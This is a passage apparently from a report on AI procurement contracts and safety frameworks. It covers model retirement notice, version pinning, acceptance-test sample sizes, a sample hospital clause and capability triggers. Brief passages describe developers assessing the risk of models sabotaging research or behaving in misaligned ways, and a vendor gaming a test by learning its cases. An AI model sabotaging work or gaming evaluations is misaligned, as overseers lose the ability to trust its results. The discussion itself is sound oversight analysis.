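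Contracts with Compustar's longest-standing customers had more contingency clauses, which is hard to reconcile with simple substitution. But the study measured the length of the relationship rather than trust itself. As two firms develop shared routines, replacing the partner becomes more expensive. They may plan for contingencies because they have more to lose if the relationship breaks down, even if they trust each other no more than before.

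The Indian software industry offers better evidence for substitution. For *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, Banerjee and Duflo (2000) collected data on 230 customised software projects by 125 firms. Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* that nobody knows how difficult such a project is until the work begins. If it runs late, each side can blame the other, so a clause that makes whoever is at fault pay is of little use.

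A fixed price protects the client but makes the software firm pay for any overrun, and it lets the client keep asking for more at no extra charge. Payment for time and materials avoids both problems but lets a careless or dishonest firm run up the bill, so clients should agree to it only with firms they have reason to trust, such as those they have hired before. Older firms are also likely to get these contracts more often, because firms that nobody hires twice tend to go out of business.

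Banerjee and Duflo concluded that reputation matters. Both the original contract and the result after renegotiation varied with characteristics of the firm that plausibly reflect its reputation. But those characteristics may reflect other things too. An older firm may be better at estimating costs, or clients may give it the harder projects, for which payment by time would make sense whatever its reputation.

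Some evidence supports that second possibility. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, an analysis of 93 projects by a leading Indian vendor, found that uncertainty about the client's requirements helped explain which type of contract the parties chose, as did team size and resource shortages. The type of contract also affected the vendor's profit, so a vendor has financial reasons, unrelated to trust, to press for one type.

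These results conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of contract terms. A fixed price protects clients from a supplier who might exploit them. Reynolds's contracting officers wanted firmer prices from companies with a record of litigation, and Indian clients accepted looser ones from firms with good reputations. A procedure for handling changes is useful even when both sides are honest, because they can still misunderstand each other. This would explain why long-standing partners wrote more such clauses. No study here tests this distinction directly, but it fits the evidence better than a general claim that trust either replaces or strengthens contracts.

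Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink (2016), in *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex Ante and Ex Post*, give another reason to look at clauses by purpose. In 210 software outsourcing contracts, they distinguished terms that protect a party, coordinate the work or let the parties adapt. They could explain the extent of each kind better than the overall extent of the contract, because opposite influences partly offset each other in the total. They also found that a preference for paying by time and materials cancelled out the effect of uncertainty on how much the parties wrote, probably because a flexible price accommodates many surprises that the text would otherwise have to cover. But because the parties chose the price and the text together, the study cannot show how much text a change in pricing would save.

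This suggests that the hospital should treat the two kinds of term differently as it gets to know its vendor. After two good years, it might agree to pay by the hour for a new letter template instead of demanding a fixed quote. But it should keep the procedure for reviewing each new model, and add what it has learned from the last few replacements.

### When nobody can describe the work

Even with better clauses and a longer relationship, a buyer may still be unable to give a usable description of what it wants. This is common in biotechnology, where a company may pay for research without being able to name the product it hopes to get. Its main worry is that the researchers will spend the money on other projects. A contract cannot easily forbid this, because an outsider cannot tell which project a week of laboratory work was for.

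Lerner and Malmendier (2010), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, use a model to show that when research activities can't be verified, the funder should have an option to end the agreement and take broad rights to the resulting property. The researchers stay on the project because they could lose both the funding and the rights. The option must also be costly to use, or the funder could end a successful project just to seize the results.

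Lerner and Malmendier tested the idea on about 580 research agreements. As predicted, agreements more often combined termination rights with broad property rights when the parties could not specify a lead product candidate. Funders might want a way out for other reasons, such as the risk of early research or knowing less than the researchers about its quality. Lerner and Malmendier therefore looked at how terms varied with the research firm's finances and abilities and with the type of funder, and they argue that the pattern favours their own account. The study shows which agreements gave funders these rights, but not whether the rights kept researchers honest.

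Although the hospital cannot define a good discharge summary well enough for a judge to enforce, it can write a clear right to leave into the contract. On this reasoning, the threat to leave is credible only if the hospital can take what it needs with it, including its test cases, its templates and its physicians' corrections. An exit fee of, say, two months' payments would reassure the vendor that the hospital won't threaten to leave every time it wants a discount. A much larger fee would make the threat no longer credible.

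### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The parties in all these studies chose their own terms, so differences between contracts may reflect differences between projects. If buyers write the most detailed contracts for the hardest projects, those contracts will tend to have more overruns even if the detail helps. Mooi and Ghosh (2010), in *Contract specificity and its performance implications*, argue that parties to IT purchases choose the level of detail that limits both the cost of drafting and the cost of later trouble. A five-page contract that suits one buyer may therefore be reckless for another. Drafters can use the studies to learn what experienced parties worry about, but not to predict what adding a particular clause will achieve.

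AI models also change faster than aircraft engines did. An engine stayed in production for years, and its faults became known. The Air Force approved 147 engineering changes for the first supplier's engine in 1976 and 47 in 1984, although the number jumped again in 1988. Contracting officers told Reynolds that they judged uncertainty by an engine's age. A model that lasts four months is replaced before its faults become well known. The hospital will learn a good deal about its vendor over four years, but each new model will start with its own unknown faults.

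Compustar's customers bought IT in the 1990s, when it was changing quickly, but they are a weaker match than they might seem because half of Compustar's projects lasted seven weeks or less. The partners worked together for a long time under a series of short contracts, so they could put what they had learned into the next one. A hospital that signs a single four-year contract loses those chances to revise the terms unless the contract provides for them. The hospital could put price, data protection and exit rights in a main agreement, and attach a short schedule for each model that lists its tests, known weaknesses and any agreed workarounds.

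Letting each schedule expire with its model would also keep the contract from filling up with warnings about faults that no longer exist. Argyres and colleagues observe that parties rarely remove a contingency from a contract, because it takes a long time to become confident that the event won't happen. With a new model every four months, the parties may never become that confident, so someone should have to decide for each one which warnings to carry over.

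Differences in enforcement also limit the comparison, especially for safety frameworks. The two engine suppliers and their affiliates were involved in 89 decided cases between 1960 and 1988, and everyone who negotiated with them knew that a dispute could end up before a judge or an appeals board. Safety frameworks have no such enforcement, so the Indian study is a closer match. Olken reproduces a ranking that put India among the ten hardest of 178 countries in which to enforce a contract. Even there, a dissatisfied client could hire a different firm next time, whereas members of the public who dislike how a developer tests its models face the risk whether or not they are customers.

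That difference affects how to read all of this evidence. When a Compustar project went wrong, the losses fell mainly on Compustar and its customer, so both had good reason to decide carefully how much to write. A bad gap in the hospital's contract can also harm patients. Economists can plausibly infer from a long record of engine contracts that the parties left out what was not worth writing. The same inference does not work for a safety framework, because a missing detail may matter a great deal to people who had no say in the drafting.

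## Customer contracts when the vendor replaces the model

The hospital group has decided to ask for 60 days' notice before each replacement. That term works only if the contract also defines what counts as a replacement and specifies what the group may do if the new model is worse.

### Identifying the model

Vendors name models at several levels. In Microsoft's terms, a family is a generation such as GPT-5, a variant is a size within it such as GPT-5-mini, and a version is a dated release, which developers often call a snapshot. A contract for "GPT-5" would let the vendor change versions freely and perhaps variants too. A contract that names an undated alias gives the customer little more protection. When OpenAI announced that it would retire a dated snapshot of GPT-5-mini, a customer had to ask, in *Clarification needed*, whether the undated name would still work and which model it would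 then point to.

Naming an exact model in the contract may not prevent the vendor from replacing it. On 8 October 2026, only 56 days after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use, Google began answering requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the software making those requests kept running. The contract should therefore define the model as the version that actually produces the drafts, and treat an answer from any other version as a replacement. It should also list the vendor's instructions, filters and tools, because these can change too.

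The contract also needs to define "successor". If it means whatever model the developer recommends, the successor can change during the notice period. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* named GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, which was due to shut down in December. By 18 November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, so a customer that had started testing in August had tested a model that was no longer recommended. Microsoft says it names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved.

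A recommended successor may also be unusable. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app reported that its data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or on Google's global service. The hospital would do better to define a successor as a model that drafts the same letters, keeps the data in the same places and passes the agreed test.

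### Keeping one version

Version pinning is a promise to keep one identified model version available and unchanged for a stated period. No large platform promises anything close to four years in its standard terms. Microsoft retires a model 18 months after launch, or sooner if the model's developer sets a shorter life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest retirement date for each new model, about a year after its release, and Anthropic tells users it has historically deprecated most models at around that age.

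A 12-month pin is therefore a realistic request. The hospital would test three replacements in four years instead of eleven, but it would give up any improvements the vendor made in between. For discharge summaries that a physician checks anyway, this looks like a good trade, provided the pin does not block security fixes.

The hospital must also decide what should happen if the pin expires before it has approved a new version. Microsoft offers three settings for its standard deployments. The customer can move when a new default version appears, move only when the old version retires, or never move automatically, in which case the service stops at retirement. The last setting may be the safest for the hospital. Physicians would notice missing drafts immediately and could write letters by hand for a few days, but an untested model could leave out stopped medicines for weeks before anyone noticed.

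A vendor can also upgrade customers automatically before they have had a fair chance to test the new model. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved customers on its regional Standard service to GPT-5.1. That service had not offered GPT-5.1 before, so customers could have tested it only through another type of deployment.

### How much notice the large vendors give

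The hospital's vendor probably builds its product on a large developer's model, so the vendor cannot easily promise more notice than it receives. Google Cloud announces a retirement date only after releasing the next stable version and sets no minimum notice in days, while the others publish figures. The Microsoft and Google Cloud terms below date from May 2026, and the rest from October to December. Periods stated in months are converted to approximate days.

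| Platform | Notice before retirement | Other terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At least 180 days; 90 for specialised and image models; as little as 14 for previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Earliest retirement about 365 days after release |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days; 30 for previews | Retirement about 550 days after launch; replacement open for testing about 90 days before; shorter notice for security or compliance problems |
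| Google Cloud | No number of days | New access ends about 30 days before retirement |
| Google's Gemini API | From same-day to 29 days in late 2026 | Requests may go to a newer model automatically |

The last row describes practice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, records that Google gave customers 29 days' notice before redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had changes that could break existing software. For Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released on 13 October, it gave 14 days' notice.

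A published minimum notice period tends to become the usual one. Some of Anthropic's 2025 announcements gave about six months' notice, but every retirement date it announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days. If the vendor needs 20 of those days to adapt its product, the hospital has 40 left for testing. The contract should require the vendor to pass on any notice from its supplier within, say, two working days, so the hospital can start planning before the vendor has finished adapting its product.

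Vendors can change their published notice policies. In August, OpenAI's list of exceptions to its six-month minimum did not mention image models. By mid-November the list gave them three months, and on 10 November OpenAI had announced that its GPT Image 2 model would shut down after 92 days. OpenAI also brought forward a deadline for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples. Customers who had been told they could start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027 learned that the cutoff would be 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). A customer that depends on a notice period should write its length into the contract instead of linking to a web page.

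### The retirement of GPT-4o

If a vendor promises notice without saying how much, it can decide for itself what the promise means, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its consumer app, ChatGPT, without notice. After protests it brought the model back, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, as the programmer Willison (2025) recorded. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. Business customers could keep it inside their custom assistants until 3 April.

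Those dates did not affect companies that reached the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software call a model. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller version of each on 14 January 2027. That gave customers 92 days' notice, about half of the six months that OpenAI's policy sets for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted the shorter notice and said that OpenAI gave no reason for it. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, so OpenAI may have had a justification it did not publish. By the end of October, at least one developer had complained publicly that OpenAI had not given the required notice, but the date had not changed by late November.

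The replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per unit of text than any of the four models. But by default it reasons before answering, which can raise the total bill, slow the answers and break older software that expects the model to call other programs in a certain way. A promise of a cheaper or more capable successor would not have protected a customer against these problems.

The retirement date also depended on where a customer bought the model. Under its schedule from June, Microsoft would retire GPT-4.1 on its Azure cloud on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI shut the model down. Fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 could run on Azure until October 2027, while those on OpenAI's API had to stop when the original model did. The hospital should therefore ask which platform its vendor uses and require notice if the vendor moves to another.

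### How many cases an acceptance test needs

An acceptance test is an agreed check that a new version must pass before the hospital has to use it. The test is needed even if the new version performs better on average. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said it was impossible to prevent a new model from doing worse on some uses, especially where customers had tuned their prompts to the old model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

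Suppose the hospital defines a serious error as one that two physicians agree could change a patient's treatment, such as a wrong dose. The current model makes such an error in 2 per cent of drafts, before physicians correct them, and the hospital wants to know whether the new model's rate is 3 per cent. In a group that discharges 50,000 patients a year, that increase would mean 500 more drafts with serious errors for physicians to catch each year.

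A trial of 200 cases per version would produce about four errors from the old model and six from the new one. By luck alone, the worse model would do as well as the better one, or beat it, in nearly a third of such trials. To find the right number of cases, the parties have to choose two risks. A 5 per cent significance level means that, if the models are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5 per cent of the time. A power of 80 per cent means that the test will detect the stated rise four times in five if it is real. The approximate number of cases for each version is then:

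n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, n is 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800. Larger rises are much easier to detect:

| Serious errors rise from 2% to | Cases needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| 3% | 3,800 |
| 4% | 1,100 |
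| 5% | 580 |
| 8% | 200 |

A 200-case trial is still worth running because it can reveal a severe problem before anyone spends time on a bigger test. It would reliably catch a fourfold rise in serious errors but would detect a rise from 2 to 3 per cent at most about one time in ten.

The hospital can reduce the number of cases it needs by giving both versions the same past cases and comparing the results case by case. Suppose the new model repeats three quarters of the old model's errors, fixes the rest and adds enough new ones to bring its error rate to 3 per cent. About 1,600 cases would then be enough, because only the cases on which the models differ help show which is better. If the two models' errors are unrelated, using the same cases barely reduces the number needed.

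The wording of the pass mark matters as much as the number of cases. "The new version passes unless it is significantly worse" favours the vendor, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference. The hospital should instead ask for evidence that any increase in the error rate is below a set limit. For example, the contract could require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase to lie below one percentage point. If both models have a 2 per cent error rate, the new one would pass a test with 3,100 unpaired cases per version four times in five. With 200 cases per version, it would nearly always fail. This wording therefore gives the vendor a reason to pay for a large enough test.

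Repeating the test at every replacement raises the chance of a false alarm. When two models are equally good, a test at the 5 per cent level wrongly finds a deterioration in about 2.5 per cent of comparisons and an improvement in another 2.5 per cent. Over eleven replacements, the chance of at least one false deterioration is about 24 per cent. Pinning the model for a year at a time reduces it to about 7 per cent. A contract can also let either side ask for a second test on fresh cases before a failure takes effect.

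Running the models costs little, but physicians would need more than 300 hours to judge 3,800 drafts at five minutes each. Another AI model could screen the drafts for possible errors. Physicians would then check the drafts it flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors it misses. The hospital should keep the test cases secret from the vendor and replace some of them each time it runs the test. Otherwise the vendor could improve its score without improving the product.

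### The right to refuse

If the new version fails, the simplest right for the hospital is to stay on the old one for a while, and some platforms already sell this. Under its *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, the data company Databricks gives customers three months after a retirement notice either to move to a new model or to shift the old one to capacity reserved for them, where it can run past its end date. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for the same purpose. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates on its commercial service, but its standard terms for US government customers contain an exception. If a replacement reaches the government cloud less than 30 days before the old model's retirement, Microsoft postpones the retirement until the two have overlapped for at least 30 days.

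That rule would suit the hospital well because it applies automatically, without anyone having to prove that the vendor acted unreasonably. If the replacement arrives late, the vendor has to wait while the hospital completes its test. Without such a term, extensions depend on the vendor's goodwill. In September 2026 Google postponed one image model's retirement from October to the following March, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The extension must have helped customers who were behind schedule, but they could not have planned on it.

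The hospital cannot stay on the old version forever, because the vendor's supplier will eventually switch it off and running it for one customer becomes expensive. The contract therefore needs a time limit, such as 90 days, after which the hospital may leave without a fee if no version has passed. The parties can settle in renegotiation whether the hospital should also get a lower price while it waits.

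### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators faced a similar problem before hospitals began using language models. A US manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the device's software learns from new data, the manufacturer might have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, when they first submit a device to the FDA. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

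The FDA's guidance asks for three things in the plan:

- A description of the changes. It should be specific enough for the agency to assess each one, and say whether the manufacturer will make it automatically or by hand, and for all users or only some.
- A protocol for making and testing them. This covers the data, any retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the way the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
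- An assessment of their impact. The manufacturer compares the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes might interact, and explains how it will control the risks.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that finds lung nodules on scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow it to add a third make after retraining. The manufacturer would collect scans from that scanner, keep some of them out of the training data, and test the new version on those. The plan permits the release only if the software finds at least the agreed share of nodules without too many false alarms. The plan does not cover diagnosing a different disease, because that changes what the device is for. A change that the plan does not list, or that the manufacturer tests in some other way, falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

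The drafting tool in the hospital's contract may not be a medical device at all, but its contract can use the same method. The main difficulty is the description. A manufacturer can say exactly what it means to add a scanner, while no one can describe the model that the vendor will offer in two years. The hospital can get round this by describing the limits within which a replacement must stay, and sorting changes by how far they go:

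| Change | What the contract requires |
| --- | --- |
| Urgent security fix | Install at once, explain within two working days, then run a short test |
| New model version for the same task, with the same tools and data terms | 60 days' notice and a full acceptance test |
| New tool, new use, new data location or longer data retention | A signed amendment |

Under such a plan, a vendor could not have introduced the 30-day retention of June 2026 as an ordinary model update. It would have had to ask the hospital, which could have stayed on the older model in the meantime. The plan also saves the vendor from negotiating each routine replacement from scratch.

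### When the vendor changes the terms

Vendors often reserve the right to change their standard terms as well as their models. American courts generally require notice of new terms and some form of assent to them. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted a revised contract on its website that added charges and sent disputes to arbitration. A customer kept using the service for four years without knowing about the changes. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the customer was not bound, because nobody has to keep checking a website for changes to a contract. The same court reached a similar result in *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023). Amazon argued that its delivery drivers had accepted new terms by continuing to work after an email about them, but it could not show that the email had given them adequate notice.

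Courts have limited even clauses that expressly permit changes. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court decided that a bank's right to change its account terms did not let it add an arbitration clause, because the original terms had not dealt with how to resolve disputes. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the company could rewrite it at any time, even for disputes that had already arisen, and so had not really committed to arbitrate.

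These cases give the hospital limited help. They concern individuals who had no chance to negotiate, and a court may be more willing to enforce a change clause against a large organisation that signed it. They also concern changes to a contract's wording. If the hospital's contract promises access to "the vendor's current model", the vendor can replace the model without changing the wording, and a judge may see the replacement as performance of the contract.

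Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive protects consumers when the service itself changes. A trader that supplies a digital service over time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader explains the change clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The consumer can't end the contract on this ground if the trader lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and it still does what the contract requires.

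The directive protects only consumers, so a patient who pays for a health app would have these rights but the hospital would not. The hospital can still copy the structure of Article 19 into its contract. In effect, the article lets the trader choose between keeping the old version available and letting the customer end the contract, which is roughly what the hospital wants.

### What signed contracts contain

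Few contracts seem to have such terms. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed agreements for technology services and development signed since the start of 2023. It found that AI-specific provisions were rare, even though one would most expect to find them in these contracts.

The sample is biased because American companies generally file only contracts that matter a great deal to their business, which would seldom include a hospital's subscription to a drafting tool. Some parties may also have put their AI terms in order forms or online policies that they did not file. A contract without the word "AI" may still regulate model changes through a general clause on software updates. Even so, the finding suggests that the hospital cannot expect a settled market standard to copy. A buyer as large as the US government can write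 its own terms, as the General Services Administration did when it proposed an AI clause for federal contracts in 2026. A hospital group will usually have to start from the vendor's form and add a page of its own terms.

### A sample clause

That page might read as follows:

1. "Model" means the version identified in the Schedule, with the instructions, filters and tools listed there. If any other version answers the Hospital's requests, the Vendor has replaced the Model.
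2. The Vendor will keep the Model available and unchanged for 12 months. It will give at least 60 days' written notice before replacing the Model, and access to the proposed replacement throughout that time.
3. The Hospital will test both versions on the same 3,100 or more past cases. The replacement passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase in serious errors lies wholly below one percentage point.
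4. Until a replacement passes, the Vendor will keep the Model running, for up to 90 days after the notice ends. If none has passed by then, the Hospital may end this agreement without a fee and take its templates, test cases and corrections with it.
5. The Vendor may make an urgent security change without notice. It will explain the change in writing within two working days, and the Hospital may then test the changed Model under paragraph 3.
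6. A new use, tool or data location, or a longer period of data retention, requires a signed amendment.

The vendor can keep its promise in paragraph 2 only if the model's developer keeps supplying the pinned version. If the developer redirects requests to another model after 14 days, the vendor will be in breach, and the hospital will be able to claim damages but will no longer have the version it was promised. Before signing, the hospital should ask to see the developer's terms or require the vendor to reserve capacity for the pinned version.

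The test in paragraph 3 can be unfair to the vendor. With 3,100 cases, an equally good model could fail it up to one time in five if the two versions make unrelated errors. The hospital's physicians also decide what counts as a serious error, and they may have come to prefer the old drafts. An outside reviewer who doesn't know which version wrote each draft would help reduce this bias but would add expense. The test also counts only serious errors.

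Paragraph 5 is the easiest to abuse, since the vendor decides what is urgent. When Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its new models, its reason was to detect attacks, which a vendor could plausibly call security. Paragraph 6 would prevent that change, but the vendor could still add a stricter filter overnight that blocks summaries of overdoses. The hospital could narrow the exception to flaws that someone could exploit before the notice period ended.

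The hospital's right to leave under paragraph 4 helps little if every rival product runs on the same underlying model. All of them would lose the old version on the same day, and the hospital's only real alternative would be to have its physicians write the letters themselves.

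## Writing a capability trigger

A capability trigger is a term that starts a duty or a right when someone judges that a model can do a stated thing. It addresses the worry that a model has become too capable for the existing rules, whereas the hospital's acceptance test checks whether a new model is good enough to use. Safety frameworks rely heavily on capability triggers, which are hard to write because they often describe abilities that no model has shown yet.

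Suppose a developer promises: "If our models become dangerous at hacking, we will strengthen our safeguards." A trigger has six parts, and this sentence leaves all of them vague:

| Part | Wording | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | "our models" | Staff use an unreleased model for months because the developer reads the promise as covering only released ones |
| Capability | "dangerous at hacking" | Critics think a model qualifies, the developer disagrees, and the text cannot settle it |
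| Evidence | no test named | The developer runs an easy test, or a hard one with little effort |
| Decision-maker | nobody named | Everyone waits for someone else, or the team with a launch date decides |
| Deadline | none | The safeguards arrive after the release |
| Consequence | "strengthen" | One extra filter is enough to comply |

The capability is the part of a trigger most obviously open to dispute. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI once made contractual rights depend on "artificial general intelligence". A gap in any of the other five parts can also keep the trigger from working.

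### Which models count

A developer usually has several versions of a model. It may distil a large model by training a smaller one on the large one's outputs. It may also fine-tune a model for a particular use, or compress it by storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. Testing every variant in full would be wasteful, but exempting them all would leave an obvious loophole.

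Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold for which OpenAI has not already documented safeguards. That includes new frontier models, and old models if OpenAI opens them to fine-tuning or releases their weights. The framework also covers a distilled model or a small update if it is unexpectedly capable, so OpenAI has to run at least a quick test on each variant to find out whether it is.

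The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, instead lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed in full. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference in its design, tendencies or safeguards that would add risk. This approach suits compressed models well. The second condition also excludes a fine-tuned model that is known to have stopped refusing dangerous requests, even if it scores the same as its parent, whereas a rule based on capability alone would miss the change.

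The assessment of a new model depends heavily on which model it is compared with. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier because its larger models could do more. It also rated the risk of misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A customer upgrading from the previous Sonnet would therefore take on slightly more risk, even though Sonnet 5 was less capable than other models already on sale.

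Internal models, which only the developer's staff use, need their own rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, plus any internal model that Anthropic has determined poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either from automated research or from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy is also covered automatically.

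If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses those risks. A company that took four months to decide could still meet the deadline. It would be safer to start the 30 days when anyone outside the testing team first uses the model.

### From fixed tests to an argued case

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, contained fairly precise rules about evidence. In October 2024 the company replaced several of them and recorded its reasons in the policy's changelog:

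| Original rule | Replacement | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is sufficiently far from the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one |
| Full testing after three months of improvements | Full testing after six months of improvements | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
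| A sixfold safety buffer | Informal estimates of how further progress will change the results | Nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be |
| 1 per cent of computing power spent on drawing out the model's abilities | Effort that matches what a likely attacker would make | Specific methods go out of date |

The policy kept a separate rule that called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

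Anthropic had also struggled to follow the old rules, and its policy page lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days late, and it replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomous work without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic ways to get a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses had added minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

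The reasons are not equally strong. A developer shouldn't promise a buffer it cannot measure, and we would learn little about a 2026 model from a test written in 2023. But a three-day delay is a poor argument for doubling the interval, since a two-week grace period would have solved it. The change also made compliance harder to check from outside. Anyone can see whether a company ran a named test on time, but whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is a matter of judgement.

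A developer can leave its test methods open and still commit to testing at a set interval, with a minimum level of effort, and to publishing the results.

### How early the duty has to start

The testing interval matters because a model can be safe at one test and dangerous well before the next. Suppose the tests measure the longest network break-in that a developer's best model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled human would need, and experts put the danger level at 40 hours. If this time doubles every four months and the developer tests every six months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests.

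Tests also tend to understate what a model can do, because attackers may find better prompts or tools than the testers did. If the true figure is 1.5 times the measured one, multiplying this by the growth over six months gives a factor of about 4.2. The duty must therefore start at a measured score of 40 ÷ 4.2, or about 9.4 hours. A model that scores just under this could actually manage about 14 hours of work, and six months later it would reach 40 hours.

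This assumes that safeguards are ready the moment a test shows they are needed. If they take time to install, the required margin is:

margin = u × 2^((t + s) ÷ d)

Here u is the factor by which tests understate capability, t is the number of months between tests, s is the number of months needed to install safeguards, and d is the doubling time. With u at 1.5 and d at four months, the margins are:

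| Months between tests | Safeguards ready at once | Safeguards take two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

A developer can therefore shrink the margin by testing more often or by building its safeguards in advance. (The sixfold buffer in the first RSP concerned the scaling of models rather than a test score, so it is not comparable with the 6.0 in the table.)

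A fixed margin can become outdated as quickly as a fixed test. If progress speeds up and capability doubles every two months, a developer that tests every six months and has its safeguards ready needs a margin of 12 instead of 4.2. A better commitment would include the formula and require the developer to update the doubling time at every test.

The calculation needs a score that can keep doubling. A model that gets 60 per cent of exam questions right cannot double its score, and once it answers nearly all of them, the exam no longer shows how much better the next model is. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. By August Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*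 (ai.rud.is, 2026). In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A trigger therefore has to specify what happens when the tests can no longer show whether a model has reached it.

### Acting before there is proof

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway and released the model with them.

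The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. But classifiers sometimes block harmless questions, and security controls slow down employees. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have avoided these problems for a while, but the proof might have come from an attack.

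Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

By September 2026 Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Because the company had adopted the safeguards as a precaution, it had been running them for more than a year before this model appeared. That does not prove Opus 4 needed them, but the company had time to find and fix faults while less capable models were in use.

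The policy was precautionary because it placed the burden on Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, the stronger safeguards applied. Under a policy that required proof of danger, the same evidence would not have triggered them.

For automated research, Anthropic took less demanding precautions. In 2025 it wrote a practice report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, although that model had not crossed the research threshold. Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6, explaining that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

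A developer can easily act early when the duty is to write a report. If the duty is to stop training, the developer will be much more tempted to wait for proof, and the quality of the assessment may suffer. It therefore makes sense to attach light duties to early, uncertain signs and reserve heavy ones for stronger evidence.

### Rewording the automated research threshold

Anthropic added its automated research threshold in October 2024 out of concern that AI systems able to speed up AI development might advance faster than anyone could evaluate the risks. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

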